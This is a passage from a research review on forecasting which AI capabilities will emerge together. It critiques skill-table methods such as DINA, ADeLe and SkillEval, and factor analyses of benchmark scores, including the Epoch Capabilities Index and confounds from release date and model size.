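Kuang and colleagues relied on experts to identify the concepts in their accounting questions. They took 70 concepts, such as fixed assets and long-term investment decisions, from the syllabus of China's exam for certified public accountants. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance wrote three questions for each concept, 210 in all. The two who hadn't written a question checked it and independently chose its concepts from the list, and all three discussed any disagreement. Agreement was 0.937 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

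That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to agree on what a question tests when someone wrote it to test that. In a more informative check, five auditors labelled six of the questions without seeing the original labels, and four of them chose the intended concept every time. But all five were told to name the primary concept, so the check couldn't have revealed whether the labels omitted a second skill.

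The table probably leaves out at least one skill that every question needs, the ability to read Chinese. Falcon-7B, which had little Chinese in its training data, mastered none of the 70 concepts, and Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the language. If a later version of the model learned Chinese, it might gain many accounting concepts at once, and no one could have predicted this from the table.

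The expert table was more useful for finding gaps in existing tests. The same experts labelled 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an older Chinese benchmark. The questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, and 13 of them involved commercial law. No statistical method could use these questions to estimate when models will learn the 32 missing concepts.

Kuang and colleagues also report that their fitted model reproduced about 94% of the answers, compared with 75% for the better of two alternatives. They computed this on the same answers they used to fit the model. Their formula predicts answers from hidden question and model scores, and the table influences those scores only through a separate term. The model could therefore fit the answers well even if the table were poor.

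Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* that experts often overlook steps that have become automatic for them, and that different experts often label the same item differently. When experts overlook steps, their labels leave out skills. Labelling by hand is also too slow for benchmarks with thousands of items.

Zhang and colleagues instead had language models label a 26-question thermodynamics test that has an expert table of students' misconceptions. When they gave a model a fixed list to choose from, it applied too many labels, such as attaching misconceptions about heat to questions merely because they contained the word "temperature". They then told the model to check that the question tested the concept, that the misconception could plausibly lead to a wrong answer, and that it matched one of the wrong options. Later they added worked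 examples from five physics education researchers.

Over-tagging by keyword is particularly bad for co-emergence forecasts because keywords recur, so the same spurious skill ends up on many items. Zhang and colleagues compare candidate tables by how well each explains the answers of about 614 students, but they don't treat a better fit as proof that a table lists the right skills.

### Question texts corrected by responses

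Liu and colleagues, who used DINA for their mathematics problems, first worked out which skills each problem needs from the question texts, then revised those assignments using the models' answers. Their raw data covered 4,491 models and 1,324 items. They kept 2,765 models and 903 items, dropping any model or item with an average success rate below 5% because such extreme results provide little information about skills. This is sensible for diagnosis, but it removes the items that hardly any model can solve yet, which test the capabilities that have yet to emerge.

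To make the first table, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They embedded each question together with its worked solution, compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped neighbouring items, with a penalty for mixing the benchmark's seven official question types. This gave 28 groups of at least ten items each. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, summarised the skill behind each group, and the researchers checked each summary against the group's characteristic keywords.

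The first table gives each item exactly one skill, that of its group. Under DINA, this implies that items in the same group always emerge together and that items in different groups never emerge at the same instant. Any subtler forecast has to come from the revision.

The revision tests whether changing each of the 25,284 entries (903 items times 28 skills) would better explain which models got the item right. It gives each original entry a 90% prior probability of being correct, so the answers must favour a change by more than 9 to 1 before it becomes more likely than not. With 2,765 models, even a small improvement can meet this threshold. If a change raises the probability of each model's actual answer by an average of just 0.1%, the answers together favour it by about 16 to 1.

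Liu and colleagues describe three patterns in the revised table:

- **Agreement.** Some items keep their original skill. Evaluating *i*⁵ + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1, still needs only the complex-number skill.
- **Augmentation.** Other items gain a skill. One asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. Its text placed it under "range of functions", and the answers added "solve equations", which the worked solution does require.
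- **Reclassification.** In a few cases the original skill disappears. One problem gives two quadratic equations with a common root and asks for the possible values of *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are coefficients. The solution passes through *r*³ = 1, which made the text look like a complex-number problem. The revised table lists solving equations and the range of functions instead.

In these examples, the answers seem to help add a missing skill and remove a spurious one. Other changes are less convincing. One item asks for the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700, and another for the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Both start with the same skill and gain "game theory with integers". In their notes, Liu and colleagues dismiss the addition as noise for the odd integers but explain it as strategic reasoning for the subsets. If the same change can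 be read as either noise or a discovery, a plausible explanation after the fact is weak evidence that an item needs the skill.

The extra skills may partly reflect how difficult the items are. DINA treats mastery as all or nothing, so when one item is much harder than the rest of its group, adding a skill that only strong models have can improve the fit whether or not the item needs it. "Solve equations", one of the skills that the fewest models have, was added to at least ten of the 45 items that Liu and colleagues discuss individually, including one about rolling dice and one about photographs turning out well. If some of these additions only reflect difficulty, someone using the table would predict that models will become able to solve unrelated problems together when they learn to solve equations.

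Even with the revised table, a model with every skill listed for an item solves it only 53% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a model that lacks at least one. With an emergence threshold of 50%, many items would therefore not emerge even once a model had every listed skill. One possible reason is that the table omits some of the skills these items need.

Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the right table. They started it from a copy of that table with a random 10% of the entries replaced by coin flips. With 1,000 items, 30 skills, 3,000 simulated models and success rates of 70% with the required skills and 30% without, the procedure recovered nearly the whole table. It got 98% of the individual skill judgements right, but the complete skill profile for only 61% of the models. Recovery was probably worse in the real application. The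 procedure started there from one skill per item rather than a nearly correct table, and DINA, which generated the simulated data, is at best an approximation for real data.

The profiles differ between model families. Averaged over a family's models, the estimated probability of having a skill is typically between 0.55 and 0.75 for Qwen, which is strong in almost every skill. DeepSeek models are uneven, with 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations. Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral mostly fall between 0.25 and 0.45. Uneven profiles are more useful to a forecaster because they suggest which skill will arrive last. In a DeepSeek model, a task that needs both divisors and vectors would probably emerge only once the model could handle vectors. Qwen's flatter profile gives less guidance. Because profiles differ, two tasks might also emerge together in one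 family and separately in another.

Newer model generations usually have more skills, as Qwen-2.5 does compared with Qwen-1. LLaMA is an exception. The LLaMA-2 models in the data average 28.5% accuracy, while the three LLaMA-3 generations average between 12% and 16%. The 5% filter may have caused this by removing most of the weak LLaMA-2 models and leaving an unusual sample. Average mastery ranks all the models almost exactly as accuracy does (a rank correlation of 0.96), so anything the diagnosis adds must come from which skills each model has mastered.

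### Fixed scales of demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", doesn't use any model's answers to build its table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* defines 18 scales on which raters score every item:

| Kind of demand | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
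| Knowledge (5) | natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or on the internet); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A separate measure records how hard an item's answer is to guess. Each scale has a rubric describing levels 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate each of 16,108 items on every scale. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and three similar statements might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for modelling other minds.

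The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve an item of level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. The rule of thumb is very approximate. For example, one of ADeLe's illustrations gives the Sally–Anne task a possible level of 4 for modelling other minds, but most children pass it by about age five. In that task, a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away.

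Five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale to check GPT-4o's ratings. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement was lower, at 0.74, when a much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did the rating.

A rating depends only on the item, the rubric and the rater, so the choice of tested models doesn't affect it. A model's ability is also computed from its own results alone, as the level at which it succeeds half the time on items where no other demand is higher. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, for example, and testing another model wouldn't change that number. In Liu and colleagues' method, a new generation of models could change the skill table. The ADeLe Team objects that factor analysis can't detect a skill that nearly all models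 have or nearly all lack, and the same objection applies to Liu and colleagues' method.

Graded demands also help prevent merging errors. One distilled DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, while a hard OlymMATH item has demands of around 4 or 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science benchmark, than on the easy version of OlymMATH, because GPQA requires more scientific knowledge, even though it demands less reasoning. In a skill table with a single "reasoning" entry, success on all four benchmarks would appear certain to emerge together.

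### How fine the skills should be

The forecast depends on how many skills the table uses, ranging from all tasks emerging together if one skill covers everything to none doing so if every item has its own skill.

Defining skills more finely also leaves less data on each one. Liu and colleagues have about 32 items per skill in their first table, and Kuang and colleagues wrote three per concept. Suppose each item needs one skill, and models succeed at Liu and colleagues' average rates, 53% with the skill and 15% without. If a model had to get at least two of three items right to be credited with the skill, about 45% of the models that have it would be missed. If it had to get at least 11 of 32 right, only about 1% would be.

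A reasonable compromise is to split a skill only when the data show a need. If some models do well on one half of a skill's items and badly on the other, and other models do the reverse, it is probably two skills. If scores on both halves always rise together, splitting the skill gains nothing for now.

### Skills that humans need and skills that models use

Most tables describe how a person would solve the item. Experts list the steps they would take, and Liu and colleagues embedded written solutions. ADeLe explicitly doesn't assume that humans and AI systems share a structure of abilities, but its levels still refer to how many people could solve an item. A model may instead remember the answer or solve the item in a different way, and ADeLe's atypicality scale captures this only in part.

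One of Liu and colleagues' items shows how this can go wrong. It asks for the smallest real number at which √((*x*−3)² − (*x*−8)²) is defined. The worked solution gives two methods, expanding the squares or noticing that *x* must be at least as close to 8 as to 3. The revised table adds a skill that, according to Liu and colleagues, captures the second method. But a solver needs only one of them. If their interpretation of that skill is right, the item belongs in an "or" model such as DINO, and DINA would predict too late a date for its emergence.

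### Different tables that fit equally well

Suppose every model tested so far has either both skill 1 and skill 2 or neither, and some of these models can do a particular task. Whether we list the task as needing skill 1, skill 2 or both, we predict the same results for these models. But suppose a second task needs only skill 1. If the first task also needs only skill 1, the two tasks are certain to emerge together, but if it needs only skill 2, they will do so only if both skills emerge at the same time. Test results can't distinguish these cases until someone trains a model that has one skill without the other.

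This is likely in practice because developers tend to improve many skills at once. Liu and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee for recovering the right table, but it assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the models. Their 2,765 models could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 28 skills.

ADeLe's developers have made somewhat conflicting statements about how much the choice of skills matters. In their paper, they report that none of the alternative sets they tried came close to ADeLe's in predictive or explanatory power. In a later explainer, the ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters little, as long as researchers test it by prediction and keep the useful dimensions. Even if that is true for predicting single items, tables that predict them equally well can still lead to different forecasts of which tasks will emerge together.

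A forecaster can partly address this by forecasting with every table that fits about as well as the best one. If every table gives a pair of tasks a high chance of emerging together, the choice of table matters less. Where the forecasts differ, the most useful new data would come from models that have only one of the skills in question, such as early checkpoints or models trained on a narrow range of material.

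## How many separate skills benchmark scores reveal

A detailed skill table can improve on the general-factor baseline only if AI models differ in more than their overall ability. Researchers have tried to find out whether they do by counting the dimensions in benchmark scores, and their answers range from one to eight.

### How researchers count dimensions

Suppose researchers have many models' scores on ten benchmarks. They rescale each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, so the total variance is 10. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds a series of weighted sums of the scores, with the squared weights in each adding up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most across models. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

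If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance in scores. If the correlation is 0.7, it accounts for 73%. A dominant first component therefore mostly reflects the fact that the scores are correlated, and it doesn't explain why they are. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, it is 63%.

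Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from:

$$x_{ij}=\sum_{k}\lambda_{jk}f_{ik}+e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of AI model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $f_{ik}$ is the model's level on factor $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The term $e_{ij}$ covers whatever affects this benchmark alone, such as an odd answer format. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. PCA has no term like $e_{ij}$, so effects specific to one benchmark can end up in its components.

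The analyst still has to decide how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, meaning that the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. This is lenient when there are few models. In random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, about 18 components would pass. Parallel analysis is stricter. It generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the components with more variance than their counterparts in the random tables.

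Even when the number of factors is right, the scores don't determine which skills the factors represent, because their directions aren't fixed. An analyst who finds a "maths" factor and a "language" factor could replace them with "overall level" and "maths minus language" and fit the scores equally well.

### Three factors, eight factors and one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao et al., 2023), an early analysis, found three factors. *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one, as did Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose figures appear in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

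| Analysis | AI models | Tasks or benchmarks | How they set the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | a method that weighs fit against simplicity | three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | structure specified in advance | general factor, about 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% variance threshold | eight factors |
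| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | one factor, 75% |

Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). The 29 models they analysed date from 2020 to early 2023, and 17 came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. With almost as many tasks as models, the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, produced similar groups. The factors were also correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so the result is compatible with a general factor above the three.

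The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues report are probably too many, because neither of their rules for choosing the number compares the factors with what chance would produce. Requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance can mean keeping small ones that may be noise. The groupings are still interesting for anyone building a skill table. GPQA and TriviaQA both test question answering, but GPQA belongs mainly to a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to one for long documents. Symbolic mathematics shares a factor with a summarisation task. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to a common need for exact wording, but they named the factors, with help from two language models, after seeing which tasks grouped together.

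In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the single factor, so it accounts for at least 58% of the variance on each. They took the benchmarks from a public site that tracks leading models, and popular benchmarks may have more in common than tasks in general do. They also gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the three tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with that average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. This suggests that Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-2 measure an ability that the standard benchmarks mostly don't, but the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

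### An index built on one dimension

The research group Epoch AI considers the general factor a good enough summary to publish as a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is essentially the one-ability model of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items, so each AI model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common still get comparable numbers, because scores from other models tested on both sets of benchmarks show which set is harder.

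The method doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the developers must choose them. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI, which now calculates the published index from 41 benchmarks, instead sets the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A single number per model fits benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that predicted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

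Simple correlations also suggest that a benchmark's subject matter has little effect on how it ranks models. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If those categories are a crude skill table, knowing that two benchmarks test the same skill raises their expected correlation by only 0.11. The correlations for individual pairs are rough, since some pairs may have as few as five models in common. A correlation of 0.7 measured on five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.98.

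Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports weak evidence of a second dimension. The analysis applied PCA to the data behind the index, keeping benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. Models rank high on the second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, relative to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

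Half is well below 75%, probably because this collection of benchmarks is more varied. The true share may be even lower, because Epoch AI filled the gaps in its table by estimating each missing score from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar known scores would also have similar missing scores, and it tends to strengthen any general pattern already in the data.

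### Release date as an explanation

Later models are better at almost everything, and that alone can produce a general factor. Suppose three equally large cohorts of models, released a year apart, are tested on two unrelated benchmarks. Within each cohort, scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The average score on each benchmark is 0 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.

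When an analyst pools the three cohorts, all of the covariance comes from the differences between years. It equals the variance of the numbers 0, 2 and 4, which is 8/3. Each benchmark's total variance is 8/3 plus the 1 within cohorts. The pooled correlation is therefore

$$r=\frac{8/3}{8/3+1}=\frac{8}{11}\approx 0.73$$

This happens to equal the overall correlation that Epoch AI reports among its 15 benchmarks. If ten benchmarks were built the same way, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis would retain only that component. A single index would also fit them well. With many such benchmarks, each model's average would be close to its cohort's average and would explain about 73% of the variance on any one benchmark. A strong general factor and a well-fitting index would therefore both appear even if models released in the same year had nothing in common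 except the year, although this doesn't show that release date produces the real figures.

The distinction matters because a forecast is usually about the next model, not about models pooled from several years. If the next cohort's average falls exactly on the emergence threshold for both benchmarks, a new model has a 50% chance of passing each. Because the scores are unrelated within a cohort, it has a 25% chance of passing both. A forecaster who used the pooled correlation of 0.73 would estimate that chance at 38%, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

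In this example, a general factor that accounts for three-quarters of the variance still leaves the timing of individual capabilities uncertain. Scores rise by 2 units a year, and models typically differ from their cohort's average by 1 unit, so a model is typically about six months ahead of or behind the trend on each benchmark. That is a large gap for someone trying to predict whether two capabilities will arrive in the same release.

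Krakauer tested the release-date explanation on 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the coding test HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed what was left. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

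In the cohort example, the same step would have reduced the correlation to zero. Release date therefore seems to explain part of the general factor in these data but not most of it. This conclusion is tentative because a straight line doesn't remove a trend that speeds up or slows down, 19 models is a small sample, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, which would raise or lower all their scores together.

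Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have started to specialise. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models respectively. Completely random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the last figure is hardly distinguishable from noise. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor. The decline could also come from the benchmarks, because as models approach the maximum score on a test, the real differences between them shrink and random error makes up more of the remaining variation.

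In the same analysis, Krakauer looked for smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted the strongest ones as signs of a trade-off between reasoning and execution. Most of this pattern is an arithmetic effect of removing the first component. That component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. A high score must then be offset by lower ones, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

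The positive correlations that remain are better evidence, because the arithmetic tends to lower correlations. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Each pair could reflect shared skills, but MATH and GPQA Diamond were also the harder tests and GSM8K and HumanEval the easier ones, and scores on tests of similar difficulty tend to rise and level off at similar times. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond also fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, so a forecast based on the earlier figure would soon have been out of date.

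### Model size as an explanation

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size matters, but most of the correlation remains without it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Parallel analysis indicated five factors before the correction and six after it.

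Kearns's stronger claim is that the dominant factor disappears in a factor model that includes size. But unlike the ordinary model, that model also applies a logistic transformation to the scores, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where percentages bunch together. Kearns also fitted a model with the transformation but without size, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

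| Factor model | Share of the shared variance in the largest factors |
|---|---|
| raw scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Transforming the scores breaks up the dominant factor, while adding size changes almost nothing. So the table doesn't support the claim that the general factor is an illusion created by size. But it should worry anyone who relies on these analyses that the same 19 tasks can appear to have one big factor or two of similar importance, depending on how the analyst scales a percentage.

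Kearns describes the three main factors in the last model as emerging in sequence as language models get larger. Simple counting and parsing come first, then tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and finally tasks that require tracking several steps, such as following objects as people swap them. If that is right, tasks in the same group should emerge at similar sizes, which is close to what a co-emergence forecast needs. But tasks of equal difficulty would also emerge at similar sizes even if they shared no skill, and factor analysis isn't good at distinguishing shared skill from equal difficulty.

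Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect scale, because the number of parameters is only one part of scale. A small recent model trained on a lot of data can beat a larger old one. The leaderboard's 4,576 models also had only 64 distinct architectures, so many were presumably closely related and had similar scores, which would make the sample less informative than its size suggests.

Correcting for model size can also remove too much. Larger models may do better on many tasks because they have gained a skill that those tasks share, in which case subtracting the effect of size also subtracts the effect of the skill. The correction can show whether some pairs of tasks are more closely linked than their common dependence on size would explain.

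### What developers choose to train

A general factor could also come from developers' choices about what to improve. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers invest in all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

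Forecasts of co-emergence would differ between the two worlds, though. In the deep world, the timing of a new capability follows from its difficulty. In the contingent world, two capabilities arrive together because a company decided to train both, and they stop arriving together when the company changes its mind. Forecasters could not predict that from a skill table, but they might be able to from information about the company's training data.

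Epoch AI notes that the Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and the models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) also finds that most generations of Claude have been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general index would suggest. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index in mathematics. If the gap closes within a few releases, it seems more likely to reflect Anthropic's priorities than a fixed structure of abilities.

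Burnell and colleagues found an earlier sign that training choices can affect abilities in different ways. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). The tuned models probably also differed from the rest in other ways, so tuning may not be the only cause.

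It would help to compare how fast different abilities have improved over several years, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the obvious source, scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Two domains will therefore appear to have improved at the same long-run rate whether or not they did, although a sudden jump in one would still be visible. *Domain-specific ECI* scores models separately in mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. Cybersecurity needs its own joint fit with 34 extra benchmarks.

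Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Until someone manages it, the contingent explanation is probably the hardest of the three to rule out, because analysts can correct for release date and size but not for training decisions that companies don't disclose.

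### Abilities that the scores can't show

Factor analysis misses any skill that nearly all the tested models have or nearly all lack, and the ADeLe Team argues that this matters more for AI than for people. The structure of human abilities is stable over time, so a factor found in one generation should still be there in the next. But new AI models replace old ones every few months, and a skill can quickly go from rare to universal. If a skill is one that a model either has or lacks, its variance is 0.25 when half the models have it but only 0.02 when 2% do, which makes it very hard to detect among the other skills.

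The ADeLe Team also points out that the tests have to cover the full range of abilities, which took psychologists decades to arrange for people. It attributes the conflicting counts in the literature to changing populations and narrow sets of tests. Finally, it argues that models' strengths and weaknesses are too uneven to be consistent with only one to three abilities. This last argument is weaker than the others, because individual models can still be quite uneven when a general factor explains 75% of the variance.

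The criticism also applies to Epoch AI's index. Its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so new releases can change the scores of old models. Fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 anchors the scale, but the other scores can still change.

Ho and colleagues concede that capability isn't one-dimensional, but defend the index as the simplest approach that could work, and say that it does work. Its estimates match experts' impressions of which models are better, and stayed very similar when the researchers changed how many scores a model needed to be included. The index also correlates with a measure that wasn't used to build it, which is how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

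This is a good defence of the index as a measure of overall progress, but it doesn't help much with forecasting which capabilities will emerge together, where the objection is stronger. Such a forecast depends most on skills that few or no models have yet, and those skills don't show up in the scores. Finding that today's models differ along one dimension doesn't imply that the next important capability will lie along it.

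A single ranking works poorly when human test-takers are included. Most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. An extension of Epoch AI's index with human baselines therefore uses four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. But it has scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits gave different sets of abilities until its developers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. That assumption is reasonable for ranking models but would be risky in a study of which capabilities emerge together, because it builds some joint improvement into the result.

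Another dimension may separate tasks with checkable answers from open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing. Models may improve faster on checkable tasks because developers can train them directly on problems that a program can mark. Benchmarks also favour these problems because they are easy to score. If open-ended abilities lag behind, most existing data wouldn't show it, and forecasts based on the general factor would put their arrival too early. In 19 of the 44 tasks in Maimon and colleagues' data, models write free text that another language model grades, and the factors don't divide neatly between these tasks and the rest. This is only weak evidence against a separate dimension, because tasks such as summarising a news article are much less open-ended than running a research project.

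Forecasters can test whether a skill table is useful more directly than by counting factors. If it is useful, then among models of similar date and size, scores on pairs of tasks that share a listed skill should correlate more strongly than scores on pairs of similar difficulty that don't. If they don't, the table adds nothing to what the general factor already predicts for those tasks.

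## How well fitted skill models predict unseen results

A skill model can fit its own data very well and still be useless for forecasting. Fitting it to some of the results and checking how well it predicts the rest is a better test than measuring that fit. Researchers have done this with thousands of AI models, but most of their tests are much easier than forecasting, and prediction scores drop sharply on the hardest one.

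The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the fitted skill model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

### Four tests, from easiest to hardest

| What researchers hold back | What the method still has to go on |
|---|---|
| some answers to known items | other AI models' answers to the same items |
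| every answer to some items | the same AI models' answers to similar items in the same benchmark |
| a whole benchmark | the same AI models' answers to other benchmarks |
| a whole family of AI models | other families' answers to the same items |

In the first test, the method predicts missing results on items that thousands of other AI models have answered, so the researchers already know how hard each item is. In the second, the method must estimate an item's difficulty from its text or its listed skills, but it can still learn from many similar items.

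Only the last two tests resemble forecasting. A forecast of co-emergence is about tasks that few or no models can do yet, or models that nobody has built yet, and often both. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for recommending AI models, makes the related point that holding back random results, or even whole datasets, tests a method only on the population of models it has already learned from. Predicting results for a withheld model family is still easier than real forecasting, because researchers usually let those models answer some items first.

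The AUC also depends on whether researchers pool all the answers or compute it separately for each AI model. Suppose half of all AI models get 80% of items right, the other half get 20% right, and every item is equally hard. Predictions based only on which half a model belongs to would have a pooled AUC of 0.80, but an AUC of 0.50 within each model, because they don't distinguish between items. A good pooled AUC can therefore come entirely from knowing which models are strong, which the general-factor baseline already captures. Forecasting co-emergence also requires predicting which tasks a particular model will be able to do.

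### How SkillEval builds its skill table

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. Its method, SkillEval, uses about 36 million answers from 3,811 language models to 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories) and IFEval (following exact instructions, such as a word limit).

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to name two to four skills for each question, describing each skill in a phrase that combines a mental process with a subject. They banned generic labels such as "logical reasoning". This produced 13,276 different phrases. They then used an embedding model and a clustering algorithm to merge the most similar phrases until 100 skills remained.

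Merging skill phrases into clusters loses a lot of detail. The average item had 2.9 named skills before merging and 1.5 after, because phrases from the same item often ended up in the same cluster. The clusters also vary widely in size. One, "truthfulness of nested statements", covers 1,880 items, including puzzles about chains of liars and a question about what caused an event, while 36% of the clusters have fewer than ten items.

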